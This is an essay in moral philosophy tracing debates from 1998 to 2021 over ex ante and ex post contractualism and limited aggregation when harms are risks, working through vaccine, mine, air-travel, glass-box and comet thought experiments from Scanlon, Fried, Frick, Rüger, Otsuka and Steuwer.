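# Limited aggregation under risk: ex ante contractualism and its problems

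## 1998 to 2012: how risk became a problem for theories that refuse to add up harms

Limited aggregation is a position in moral philosophy about when we may aggregate, or add together, the harms and benefits of different people in deciding what to do. The usual example is a choice between saving one stranger's life and curing many other strangers' headaches. Utilitarians rank options by the total well-being they produce, so they have to accept that curing the headaches is better if there are enough of them. Many people cannot believe this, and several moral theories imply that saving the life comes first however many headaches there are.

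Theories that refuse to add up harms were developed around cases in which the rescuer knows exactly what will happen to whom. Decisions about vaccines, roads and buildings instead spread a small chance of death over many people, often for a benefit as minor as a quicker journey. Since the late 1990s, philosophers have argued over what a theory that puts saving one life before relieving many headaches implies about such decisions.

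### Complaints, one at a time

Much of the argument concerns contractualism, the theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject, on their own behalf, any principle permitting it. A person's complaint is their objection to an option because of the burden it would place on them. (The same interest, put as a reason to help them, is their claim.) Complaints are compared in pairs, and a person cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. In the headache case, the dying person complains of death and each member of the crowd complains of one headache. No individual would suffer a million headaches, so on this view we should save the life.

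Philosophers usually defend this way of arguing by appeal to the separateness of persons, a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry traces to John Rawls. Someone who endures a dentist's drill today to avoid worse pain next month gets the benefit as well as the pain. When a rescuer lets one person die to relieve others, the person who dies gets none of the benefit. This explains why the rescuer owes that person a justification, but it does not obviously show that the number of people relieved could never provide one. I suspect that examples have persuaded philosophers at least as much as this argument has.

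Scanlon's best-known example is the Transmitter Room. Jones is trapped under live equipment at a television station during a World Cup match and is in severe pain. Rescuers can free him now by cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, or wait an hour until the match ends. Waiting will not worsen his injury, but it will prolong his pain. Scanlon holds that they must free Jones at once, whether a few thousand people are watching or hundreds of millions.

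Refusing all aggregation has counterintuitive results, though. Derek Parfit, one of Scanlon's main critics, suggested comparing one person suffering agony for a hundred years with a million people each suffering it for a hundred years less a day. If complaints are compared one at a time, the single person has the strongest and takes priority. In a more ordinary case, a rescuer would have to save one person from death rather than a hundred from paralysis. Scanlon did let numbers break ties between equal complaints, but the complaints in these cases are unequal.

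The natural fallback is limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation, which lets claims add up against a stronger claim only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. Alex Voorhoeve has proposed that a lesser claim is irrelevant if its holder would be morally required to give it up to save the person with the greater claim. Anyone would be required to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so headaches never count against a life. Most people think no one is required to accept paralysis to save a stranger's life, so enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death.

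### Complaints about a risk

Suppose a vaccine would spare two million people a mild illness that each of them would otherwise certainly catch. It kills one recipient in 100,000, so about twenty people would die, and nobody can tell beforehand who they will be. The illness counts as a burden of 5 and death as a burden of 100,000.

An ex ante complaint measures a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so it discounts a harm by its improbability. Each person's ex ante complaint against the vaccine is 100,000 divided by 100,000, or 1. Their complaint against going without it is 5, so everyone has better prospects with the vaccine. An ex post complaint measures the harm someone suffers in an outcome, whoever that person turns out to be. Ex post, those who die have complaints of 100,000, while the people on the other side each have a complaint of 5 for an illness. If we compare these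 complaints in pairs, using the vaccine is wrong.

Scanlon had a serious reason for adopting the ex post reading in 1998, which Suikkanen (2019) reconstructs in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. A rule might have officials pick a tiny minority at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Each person's chance of selection is minute and the medical progress benefits everyone, so beforehand no one has much to complain about. Scanlon thought the victims could plainly reject such a rule, but only if the low probability of being selected did not weaken their complaint.

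Sophia Reibetanz reached the ex post view the same year through an example about an unexploded mine. A hundred labourers are about to work a field where one of them is certain to hit the mine. Only you can clear it, and doing so in bad weather will give you pneumonia. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but if it is discounted by each labourer's 1 per cent chance of suffering it, each has a complaint of 0.1 against your 1, so you may leave the mine where it is. Reibetanz found that absurd, because somebody will be maimed, and our not knowing who seems no reason to treat that person's complaint as a hundredth of its size.

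I find the verdict hard to resist, but it supports ex post complaints less than it might seem to. Someone who adds up complaints reaches the same verdict, because a hundred complaints of 0.1 sum to 10. The case shows that something goes wrong when discounted complaints are compared one at a time, but not whether the fault lies in the discounting or in the refusal to add.

The ex post view rules out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Bob, who benefits all his life from his own and other people's driving until a blameless driver kills him on a morning walk. In a large city, over enough years, there will always be someone like Bob. His death is a greater burden than any one person would bear by going without cars, so he can reject every principle that permits driving. The same reasoning rules out almost any useful activity, because almost any such activity kills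 someone if enough people do it for long enough. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), calls this result "moral gridlock", a term she takes from the economist John Broome.

Limited aggregation does not avoid this problem. By Voorhoeve's test, a motorist would have to give up a convenient trip to save a pedestrian's life, so convenient trips are irrelevant to a death and no number of them outweighs it. This reasoning does not rule out activities that themselves save lives, such as running ambulances, because the lives they save are relevant to the deaths they cause.

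### Ashford on aid and air travel

Elizabeth Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argued that contractualism is no less demanding than utilitarianism, although contractualists had often presented it as a less demanding alternative. Later accounts, including the encyclopedia entry Ashford co-wrote, give the steps of this argument.

The argument begins with aid to the very poor, where risk plays no special part. Scanlon accepted a Rescue Principle, on which it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if you can do so with a slight or moderate sacrifice. Ashford questioned the limit to moderate sacrifices. Suppose you must give up most of your income and much of your spare time to prevent someone's agonising death. Your complaint is still clearly weaker than theirs, so you cannot reasonably reject a principle that requires the sacrifice.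 Because a great many people are in such need, contractualism is about as demanding as utilitarianism in the current world. Ashford did not consider this an objection to the theory, because she thought morality ought to be demanding when so many people are in desperate need.

If the poverty were gone, a plausible utilitarianism would require considerably less of people, since sacrifices on that scale would seldom do enough good to be worth making. But people in a rich and just society would still fly and build bridges, and some people would die as a result. One example, which derives partly from Ashford's article, is a farmer killed by debris from a passing aircraft. Ex post, the farmer's complaint is the loss of a life. Each traveller's complaint is having to live without air travel, a real but much smaller loss, and the travellers may not combine their complaints. The farmer can therefore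 reject any principle that permits flying, and victims of other useful activities can reject the principles that permit those. A society could avoid this problem only if none of its useful activities ever killed anyone. No society could achieve that, so Ashford concludes that contractualism would remain "exceedingly demanding in any practically realizable state of the world".

The half of the argument about air travel needs ex post complaints, so a contractualist who discounts the farmer's death by its tiny probability can try to permit flying. The half about aid is still fairly strong if complaints are discounted, because someone who is starving already faces a high probability of death. In a much later paper, *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon quotes Ashford on aid and grants that comparing complaints in this way pushes moral requirements towards the maximum. He treats that as a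 problem for his theory.

### Reasonable precautions

Scanlon had recognized the difficulty about risky activities in 1998. He wrote that a principle forbidding all conduct that might seriously injure somebody would be "too confining", and that people may go ahead if they take reasonable care. He compared the Transmitter Room with a plan to build new transmission towers for better television reception, during which some builders will probably suffer as badly as Jones. Scanlon still thought the project permissible, given adequate precautions and the workers' consent, because failing to prevent an accident differs from withholding help from someone who needs it now.

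Most people think something close to this, but it is much less clear that Scanlon could consistently hold it. Precautions reduce the number of deaths, but they don't weaken the complaint of a person who dies anyway, and on the ex post view that complaint counts in full. It is also not obvious for whom a ban would be too confining, since each person would lose some convenience, which is a smaller burden than death. The ban seems intolerable when we consider everyone's losses together, which contractualists are not supposed to do.

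Fried illustrates the point with the construction of a sports stadium. If the city spends $1 million to protect passers-by, four deaths are expected. Spending $10 million reduces that to two, spending $50 billion reduces it to one, and no amount reduces it to zero. If "reasonable" means doing everything that would save another life, the city must spend the $50 billion, so it will never build the stadium. If it means something less, someone has to decide where to stop, and the obvious way is to weigh the cost of further safety against the deaths it would prevent, as an aggregator would.

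A contractualist could reject the $50 billion expense as too heavy a burden on each taxpayer, but only if there were few taxpayers. In a country of 300 million people, preventing the last expected death costs about $167 per person. Losing that amount grounds only a trivial complaint compared with dying, so one-to-one comparison favours paying.

Scanlon thought that builders following his standard of care would give their workers the same level of safety whether the building will house one family or serve a whole city, while an aggregator would tolerate less safety on the more beneficial project. Fried replies that this gets aggregation wrong. The size of the benefit bears on whether to build at all. Once that is settled, an aggregator adds precautions until the next one would cost more than it is worth, and that point is the same for both projects.

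### Fried's dilemma

The stadium example is part of Fried's wider survey of how contractualists have tried to handle risk, which finds that most attempts fail in one of two ways. Judging actions by ex post complaints rules out nearly everything, while judging them by ex ante complaints ordinarily permits whatever an aggregator would permit. The vaccine example shows why the ex ante approach agrees with aggregation. If everyone faces the same prospects, 1 against 5, then the totals for two million people are 2 million against 10 million, and multiplying both sides by the same number cannot change which is larger.

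Many contractualists have looked for a middle way by counting a harm in full when it is certain and discounting it when it is only a risk. Frances Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed, but may not forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian already in the road, even if five patients die because the driver brakes. Fried objects that the distinction between certainty and risk cannot justify this difference in treatment. Strictly, no harm is certain beforehand, since even a gun held to someone's head can misfire. If near-certainty over a large population is enough, almost everything people do is certain to kill. The same vaccination programme can be described as a one in 100,000 chance of death for each recipient or as about twenty deaths, and its permissibility can hardly depend on which description is used. So either nearly all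 harms count in full, which brings back gridlock, or nearly all are discounted and aggregation governs almost everything outside philosophers' examples. Fried calls the role that remains for contractualism a "luxury concession" to people's intuitions.

She argues that Scanlon's tie-breaker also fails. Almost any act could, at worst, kill someone. If probabilities don't matter, almost every choice is therefore a tie between possible deaths. The tie-breaker then decides by numbers, so the theory ends up aggregating harms indirectly.

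Fried grants contractualists one real alternative. Where a risk falls unequally, as when a city puts a toxic dump beside a poor town that gains little from it, the town's residents can object even ex ante. A rule giving them a veto would depart from aggregation, and Fried favours something like this in some cases. But she doubts that contractualists would stick to it once the veto meant giving up large benefits, and notes that Scanlon would not ground aircraft to protect the people underneath.

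When Fried charges that contractualism is aggregation under another name, she is in places demanding an explanation. She says more than once that contractualists have not told us enough about "reasonable" care to show how it differs from weighing costs and benefits. She also openly sets aside whether two theories with the same verdicts might have different reasons for them. That question matters a good deal to a contractualist, because each person in the vaccine case can accept the risk by looking only at their own prospects, without adding in anyone else's benefit. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, which James (2012) published the same year, starts from the same dilemma and recommends the ex ante reading.

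## 2012 to 2015: judging a risky policy by each person's prospects

Aaron James preferred ex ante complaints for much the same reason that Ashford found ex post ones so demanding. Ex post, James wrote, "complaints of death will always carry the day" (quoted in Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*). But if we discount those complaints, someone will still die, and "your chances were good" may not seem much of an answer to that person. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) gave the defence of that answer that most later writers discuss.

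### Three vaccines

Frick's main example is Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill a million young children if we do nothing, and we can produce only one vaccine. Frick presents two separate choices between vaccines, and *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) combines them into a single choice.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child's life, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
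- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying because the vaccine does not work. The children's outcomes are independent of one another.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for the other 1,000. Because of a peculiarity in their genes, we already know which children those are.

We should also expect about 1,000 deaths with Vaccine 2, and the chance that nobody dies is small enough to ignore. For Frick, the difference is that with Vaccine 2 we know that someone will die, while with Vaccine 3 "there is someone whom we know will die".

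Rüger sets a child's well-being at 10 for full health, 8 for life with a paralysed leg and 0 for death. Each child then expects 8 from Vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, from Vaccine 2. Vaccine 3 offers most children 10 and the 1,000 nothing. If we measure a complaint by how much better a child would do with the other vaccine, the strongest complaints in each pair are these:

| Choice | Ex ante complaints | Ex ante verdict | Ex post complaints | Ex post verdict |
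|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | 1.99 against Vaccine 1, none against Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 2 | 2 against Vaccine 1, 8 against Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | 2 against Vaccine 1, 8 against Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 1 | 2 against Vaccine 1, 8 against Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 2 or 3 | 0.01 against Vaccine 2, 9.99 against Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 2 | 10 against either | Little to choose |

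Ex ante, Vaccine 2 is best and Vaccine 3 worst. Ex post, Vaccine 1 is best and the other two are roughly equal. Frick considers this near-tie a defect of the ex post view, because it treats a child who lost a good gamble the same as a child we knew from the start we were abandoning.

A utilitarian would prefer either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3 to Vaccine 1, because each produces about 9.99 million units of well-being and Vaccine 1 produces 8 million. Frick also prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, but he would choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, paralysing a leg of every child rather than letting the 1,000 known children die. So ex ante contractualism can differ from aggregation, at least where prospects are unequal, which is the exception Fried had already granted.

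### From one child to a million

Frick's argument for ex ante complaints begins with a single child, Clara, who will receive one of two vaccines. With Vaccine 1, one of her legs is certain to be paralyzed. With Vaccine 2, she avoids the paralysis but has a one in a thousand risk of death. If we care only about Clara's interests, we will choose Vaccine 2, since avoiding the paralysis is worth that risk. If she dies, that is a terrible misfortune, but Frick thinks she has no complaint about the choice.

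Vaccinating the other 999,999 children as well does not change Clara's chances, or how good or bad either outcome would be for her, so Vaccine 2 is still in her best interest. The same is true of every other child, so Mass Vaccination amounts to a million choices like Clara's. If we choose Vaccine 2, we can truthfully tell each child, whatever happens, that we did what was best for them given what we knew at the time. We could not say this to any of them if we chose Vaccine 1.

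The general principle, known as ex ante Pareto, is that we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than every other option. It appeals to contractualists because the justification never adds up different people's interests. A utilitarian defends Vaccine 2 to a dying child's parents by pointing to all the children who can walk, whereas Frick points to their own child's prospects. Rüger rejects the principle but calls the argument "very seductive".

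Frick also uses Clara's case to argue against the ex post view. If she would have no complaint after an unlucky result, it is odd that a child who dies in the mass programme should have one. Defenders of the ex post view usually answer that in the mass programme we were certain somebody would die. Frick objects that a child's complaint would then get part of its strength from the thought that somebody else would have died if that child had not. This again looks like aggregation, but across different possible outcomes.

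Sune Holm defended the ex post view against Frick in 2018. Holm notes that, strictly speaking, if a child who died had been spared, no other child need have died, because the children's outcomes are independent. More importantly, Frick assumes that Clara has no complaint if she dies. That follows only if we discount her complaint by how unlikely her death was beforehand, which is the point in dispute. An ex post contractualist can distinguish the decision to give a vaccine from the act of giving it. Deciding on Vaccine 2 for Clara may be reasonable, because she will probably be fine, even if giving it turns out to be wrong because she dies. In the mass programme we know beforehand that some children will die, so we know that the act will be wrong and should decide against it. This difference between the cases lies in what we know, and doesn't require any child's complaint to depend on another's.

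This makes the ex post view consistent, but not very attractive. We would have to accept a paralysed leg for each of a million children, although we would have chosen otherwise for any one of them alone. A doctor treating the children one at a time would presumably have to change vaccines once there were enough patients to make a death likely.

Holm's worry that Frick's theory could permit policies much riskier than those we now allow is harder to dismiss. On Rüger's numbers, a vaccine that failed 19 in every 100 children would still give each child an expected well-being of 8.1, which is more than Vaccine 1 offers. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, we should then accept about 190,000 deaths to prevent a million paralysed legs. Someone who finds this monstrous might conclude that life with a paralysed leg should score much higher than 8, since few parents would accept a 19 per cent risk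 of their child's death to avoid it. But a lot then depends on how we compare a risk of death with a disability, and Holm complains that Frick gives no hint of how to do so.

Frick persuaded Scanlon to give up the ex post reading of *What We Owe to Each Other*. Scanlon had done so by 2013, in a reply to Zofia Stemplowska, and, as Rüger reports, credited an earlier version of Frick's paper.

### The medical lottery

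Scanlon's original objection to ex ante complaints still needed an answer. His example was a rule that forces people picked at random into medical experiments. Suppose each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected, which would lower their well-being from 10 to 0, and that the resulting medical advances add 0.01 to everyone's expected well-being. The chance of selection lowers each person's expected well-being by only 0.0001, a hundredth of what they gain. Everyone has better prospects with the rule, so the ex ante Pareto principle seems to require it.

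Frick answers with a decomposition test, which Suikkanen describes. A procedure consisting of several voluntary actions is permissible only if each action is justifiable to every person when it is performed. The medical lottery involves drawing names and then experimenting on the people drawn. By the time the experiments begin, we know who the subjects are, and they are certain to be harmed. Each has a complaint of about 10, far more than anyone else could lose if the experiments stopped. The experiments are therefore unjustifiable, and so is the rule that requires them.

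Vaccine 2 passes the test. At the moment of each injection, it still gives that child better prospects than Vaccine 1, and the programme never requires anyone to harm a child already known to be unlucky.

The test suits contractualism fairly well. The person who straps a subject to the table owes that subject a justification at that moment, and it hardly seems enough to say that the rule offered the subject good prospects a year earlier. But this creates a difficulty for the ex ante Pareto principle. Officials could truthfully tell the subject that adopting the rule was in the subject's best interest at the time, which was supposed to be a sufficient justification in Mass Vaccination. If it is insufficient here, the principle holds only for choices that do not commit anyone to an unjustifiable act later, and a contractualist has to show that a choice meets this condition before appealing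 to everyone's prospects.

### What Frick concedes

Frick accepts that complaints, even ex ante ones, do not settle every question of right and wrong. Gareth, a miner, is trapped in a collapsed shaft and will almost certainly die unless we spend all our funds on rescuing him. We could instead use the money to make the mine safer, which would reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. We would expect this to save two lives. Gareth's complaint concerns a near-certain death, while each of the others can complain only of an additional 2 per cent risk, so Frick's theory favours rescuing Gareth, which Frick thinks is correct.

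If a million people work at the mine, the safety measures would save an expected 20,000 lives. No individual's complaint is any stronger, so the theory still favours Gareth. Frick admits that here it "goes too far". He therefore treats contractualism as an account of one important kind of moral reason among others. We should also consider how our actions affect people's well-being in general, and a large enough loss of life can outweigh what we owe to Gareth. Frick does not say exactly how many deaths this takes.

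Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could adopt the same solution. In Mass Vaccination they could say that choosing Vaccine 1 would meet the strongest complaint, but that a million paralysed legs would be too great a loss to ignore. This weakens Frick's case, because the ex post view's unattractive verdicts were a major reason for abandoning it. But an ex post contractualist would have to appeal to considerations outside contractualism to justify driving, flying, building and most other useful activities, while Frick needs them mainly when a small reduction in risk for a very large number of people competes with saving someone in much greater danger.

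### Wronging people without harming them

Frick mostly asks which policies we may adopt. In *Risking and Wronging*, also from 2015, Rahul Kumar asks how a risk can wrong someone who comes to no harm. He summarizes the argument in *Risking Future Generations* (2018) and illustrates it with an example in which a driver speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The car hits nobody, but the driver seems to have wronged both parent and child.

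On Kumar's account, you wrong people when you fail to regulate your conduct as they are entitled to expect. What they may expect depends on general principles that apply to anyone in a certain type of situation. Since nobody can list everyone who will ever be in that situation, we assess a principle from representative standpoints, such as those of a driver and a pedestrian. From each standpoint, we consider the reasons people normally have to avoid an injury, discounted by the likelihood that someone in that position will suffer it. The speeding driver imposes a higher risk than any acceptable principle would permit, which is enough to wrong the parent and child even though the car doesn't hit them. If it had, the driver might have owed them more afterwards.

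Kumar describes Frick's argument as complementary, and the two usually support the same conclusions. But Frick starts from the prospects of the particular people whom a choice will affect, given what we know about them, while Kumar starts from types of people. Kumar therefore has to decide how specific a type should be. The 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help need a standpoint of their own. If we described them only as children receiving the vaccine, each would count as facing a 0.1 per cent risk, and Vaccine 3 would look as acceptable as Vaccine 2. Kumar says that the description should use facts people can know and that we must be able to defend it morally. These conditions rule out this mistake but still leave much to judgement.

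Kumar also recognizes objections to a type of conduct that do not depend on its consequences, and these offer a more direct reply to the medical lottery. People can object to a rule that lets officials use their bodies without their consent, even if the rule raises their life expectancy.

### Risks for some, benefits for others

In Mass Vaccination, the children who run the risk are the ones who stand to benefit, but many policies put people at risk who don't benefit. Kumar also discusses one such case, in which a farmer is hit by aircraft debris. In Endörfer's version the farmer, Jeb, is Amish, never flies and loses an arm. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury, so we should expect ten injuries.

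Permitting air travel was not in Jeb's own best interest, so the ex ante Pareto principle does not apply. Ex ante contractualists permit flying anyway, because a one in a million chance of losing an arm is a smaller burden than going without air travel. That may well be right, but the argument from Clara gives it little support, because her case concerned trading one of a person's own prospects for another, not trading Jeb's prospects for somebody else's convenience.

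A more cautious contractualist could refuse to make that trade. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, a paper on regulating activities such as fracking and nuclear power, Morgan-Knapp argues that regulators should permit a risky activity only if they can expect it to make nobody worse off. Under this rule, airlines would have to offer people like Jeb something in return for the risk.

Fried returned to the subject in the 2020 chapter *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*. Fried grants that switching from actual to expected outcomes removes the main problem with Scanlon's original view, but argues that the switch creates other problems, which confine the theory to "a small set of stylized cases" that rarely occur outside philosophy. Mass Vaccination seems to be one of these cases. Real vaccines carry different risks for people of different ages and states of health, and few policies improve everyone's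 prospects.

This objection is less convincing against ex ante contractualism as a whole. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) applies the theory to a familiar conflict in public health between saving the greatest number of people and saving those most at risk. John finds that it matches our intuitions in many such cases, though it may not supply a complete ethics of risk. Frick concedes about as much in discussing the million miners.

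Endörfer raises a more specific problem about compensation. Kumar thinks that a principle permitting air travel should require due care and give anyone injured a claim to compensation. An ex ante contractualist can partly explain this, since compensation improves the prospects of everyone at risk. But suppose it would take $500,000 to compensate Jeb fully for his injury. We could promise that sum to anyone injured by debris, or we could pay all ten million people fifty cents now and give the injured nothing more. A one in a million chance of $500,000 is worth fifty cents, so both arrangements give everyone the same prospects in terms of money. If we raise the payment to a dollar, everyone has better prospects with the cash. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb, who has just lost an arm, that he is owed nothing beyond the dollar.

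One reply is that people have good reason to prefer insurance, because $500,000 matters a great deal to someone who can no longer work. Endörfer answers that a large enough payment, perhaps $10,000 each, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating the injured would cost an expected $5 million. But contractualists are not allowed to add up the costs to different taxpayers, and no single taxpayer would have to lose very much.

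This treats the two arrangements as alternatives, but people under the flight paths could ask for both. Adding the insurance would cost each of 300 million taxpayers less than two cents, and it is worth at least fifty cents to each person at risk. Comparing complaints one at a time therefore seems to favour including it, even ex ante.

Ex ante contractualists could also appeal to a general duty to help people in serious need. Endörfer thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists can rely on it too. They can then permit air travel because nobody ends up with a serious complaint, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. The second part of the dilemma is persuasive for injuries that money can fully compensate for. It does not obviously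 extend to deaths, since no payment could leave the children who die after receiving Vaccine 2 as well off as they would have been with Vaccine 1.

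## 2015 to 2021: victims who cannot be named, and the rival views

Frick rejects Vaccine 3 because we know which 1,000 children it will fail. In Rüger's variant, we test every child and find that exactly 1,000 have the gene that makes the vaccine useless, but a computer failure destroys the record of who they are. The same children will die, but as far as we can tell, each child now has an expected well-being of 9.99, as with Vaccine 2. Frick's theory therefore permits a vaccine that it ruled out when we knew who the 1,000 children were.

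Frick accepts something close to this. In Frick's version, only a very expensive test could pick out the doomed children. We may vaccinate without the test because there are limits to what we must spend on learning more about each child. So much depends on the difference between identified victims, whom we can name beforehand, and statistical victims, whom we cannot.

### Twenty-six glass boxes

In Rüger's main example, Glass Box Villain, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes you choose where to shoot. The last box has ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill Zeta, the hostage inside. The other 25 boxes have heavy glass that will stop the bullets but crack, and the debris will permanently disfigure the people in them. Disfigurement lowers a person's well-being from 10 to 9.5, and death lowers it to 0. If you refuse to choose, everyone dies.

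When you can see Zeta, contractualists agree about what to do. Zeta's complaint is 10 and nobody else's is more than 0.5, so you should save Zeta. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the last one. For all you know, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there, which gives each of them these prospects:

- If the villain shoots at the last box: (25/26 × 10) + (1/26 × 0) ≈ 9.62
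- If the villain shoots at the other 25: (1/26 × 10) + (25/26 × 9.5) ≈ 9.52

Everyone has better prospects if the villain shoots at the last box, so the ex ante Pareto principle implies that you should let that person die.

Rüger thinks this is the aggregation contractualists set out to avoid. The two figures are the total well-being in each case, 250 and 247.5, divided by 26. The ex ante view would save the person in the last box if there were 19 people in the heavy boxes but not if there were 21, although the extra hostages make nobody's injury worse. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that there is "no such thing as a sum of suffering", because no one suffers it.

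Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", and the description seems fair. Each extra hostage lowers everyone's chance of being in the last box, so a hostage can accept the gamble without considering anyone else's interests. But Frick distinguished Vaccine 3 from Vaccine 2 on the ground that with Vaccine 3 there is someone who we know will die. That is also true of the person in the last box, who is already sitting there. Frick cannot answer this by appealing to general well-being, as in the case of the million miners, because general well-being also favours the shot at the last box.

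Frick argues for giving priority to identified victims using the case of Gareth, the trapped miner. If a safer mine would benefit only one colleague, we should obviously rescue Gareth instead. Adding 99 more colleagues in the same position gives none of them a stronger claim than the first had, so if claims cannot be added together, we should still rescue Gareth.

Rüger replies that Gareth comes first here because Gareth's claim is stronger, not because we know who Gareth is. All the hostages in the opaque boxes have equal claims, so the argument gives no further reason for treating the person in the last box worse than Zeta. Someone who already accepts ex ante complaints may not want a further reason, but the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that our ignorance can weaken a complaint.

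Rüger also denies that adding up the miners' risks is like adding up headaches. If the mine stays dangerous and someone dies, that person suffers the whole harm.

### One leg against a risk to California

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, relied on a similar thought in three cases that later writers have adopted. In each, a comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States, and the government has two ways of containing it. One has a side effect in Florida that will cost a man called Bob Johnson a leg. The other endangers forty million Californians, in a different way in each case:

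- **Dust.** A dust cloud will kill exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic trait. Nobody knows who has it.
- **Wheel.** A gigantic roulette wheel in the sky will drop a ball that kills exactly one Californian. Pure chance decides where it falls.
- **Guns.** A gun points at each Californian and has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person dies is 1 − (1 − 1/40,000,000)^40,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

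The expected number of deaths is one in every case. A utilitarian would therefore take Bob's leg each time, since a death is worse than a lost leg. Under Frick's theory, we would spare the leg each time, because a 1 in 40 million risk of death gives someone only a trivial complaint. The ex ante view matched utilitarianism about the opaque boxes, but here it leads to a much worse expected result to save one man's leg.

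Otsuka would take the leg in both Dust and Wheel, because a real person will bear the full harm even though we cannot say who. In Guns, everyone might survive. Reibetanz's version of the ex post view counts a complaint in full only when someone is certain to suffer the harm, so it would treat Guns differently from Wheel. But Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, follows Otsuka in doubting that certainty can matter so much. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person on heads and another on tails. The harm is not quite certain, because the coin might land on its edge, but that remote possibility can hardly make the toss permissible.

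### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer agrees with Otsuka about Dust but disagrees about Wheel. In Dust, "the Californian with the genetic trait" refers to the same person whatever happens next. That person faces certain death if the government releases the dust, and so has a full complaint beforehand. In Wheel, "the Californian whom the ball will hit" could turn out to be anyone, and until the wheel stops, nobody faces more than a 1 in 40 million chance of being hit. Steuwer's objective ex ante contractualism therefore discounts a complaint for objective probability, which is chance in the world itself, but not for epistemic probability, which reflects only what we know.

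| Case | Frick's ex ante view | Objective ex ante view | Ex post view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Spare Bob's leg | Take Bob's leg | Take Bob's leg |
| Wheel | Spare Bob's leg | Spare Bob's leg | Take Bob's leg |
| Guns | Spare Bob's leg | Spare Bob's leg | Depends on how it treats a 63 per cent chance of a death |

Steuwer's view also protects the person in the last glass box and the children whose test results we lost.

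The proposal addresses a gap in the ex ante Pareto principle that Mahtani pointed out in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017). A person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person, so the principle gives inconsistent results unless we restrict the descriptions. Suppose the glass is clear and we can see Zeta, but the hostages have drawn numbered tickets that we cannot see. The holder of ticket 7 has a 1 in 26 chance of being Zeta, and so does the holder of every other ticket. Under those descriptions, everyone has better prospects if the villain kills Zeta.

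Frick can exclude such descriptions by considering only people we can identify. Steuwer objects that a name or a birth date doesn't affect the strength of anyone's complaint. Contractualists ask whether an act is justifiable to a person, not whether we can find that person to deliver the justification. The only fact that matters about the victim in Dust is the genetic trait, and we know it.

This is persuasive about Dust, and Steuwer has a good argument about Wheel too. If the government takes Bob's leg to avoid spinning the wheel, Bob can ask for whose sake he lost it. Nobody can ever tell him, because the wheel never spins and there is no fact about whom it would have killed.

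That reply assumes the wheel's result really is open beforehand. If the laws of physics settle everything in advance, the person standing where the ball will land is as doomed as the person with the gene. Frick takes all the probabilities in these cases to be epistemic and argues that the distinction makes no moral difference. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist and thinks depending on them makes a moral theory much less attractive.

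Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. We can choose to toss a coin, but we cannot choose to toss it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. At the level of people and coins, nothing about the past settles how it will land. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the remaining uncertainty is only ignorance. Several philosophers of probability defend chances of this kind, but it is not obvious that they draw the line between chance and ignorance where Steuwer needs it. An unknown gene is as inaccessible to a policymaker as the exact force on a coin. If microscopic facts about the coin do not count as settling the toss, Steuwer has to explain why facts about someone's DNA count as settling who will die.

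Even if objective chances exist, they may not matter in the way Steuwer supposes. Imagine two vaccines that each kill one recipient in a million, one through random mutations and the other through a gene that nobody can test for. Steuwer accepts that the second vaccine is harder to justify, because its victims never had any chance of surviving it, while the victims of random mutation did. But a parent choosing for one child would have no reason to prefer one vaccine to the other.

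Steuwer's best evidence that people care about the difference is a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. Pilots at an Allied air base had a 1 in 4 chance of surviving their missions. Sending only half of them, with more bombs and too little fuel to return, would have saved more lives but doomed those who went. The base rejected the plan. But if a truly random draw had picked the pilots, each would have started with an objective 1 in 2 chance of surviving, so Steuwer needs Frick's decomposition test to condemn the plan.

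The objective view can still sacrifice many statistical lives. If the wheel dropped ten balls, Steuwer would spare Bob's leg and accept ten deaths. Steuwer points out that choosing to save the ten people instead is hard to combine with two other judgements. Most people would accept ten deaths among forty million to spare every Californian a two-month limp, and most opponents of aggregation would save Bob's leg rather than prevent any number of limps. If we accept both judgements and also save the ten rather than the leg, our preferences are circular. Steuwer avoids this by favouring the leg, but allows that enough deaths could override Bob's complaint.

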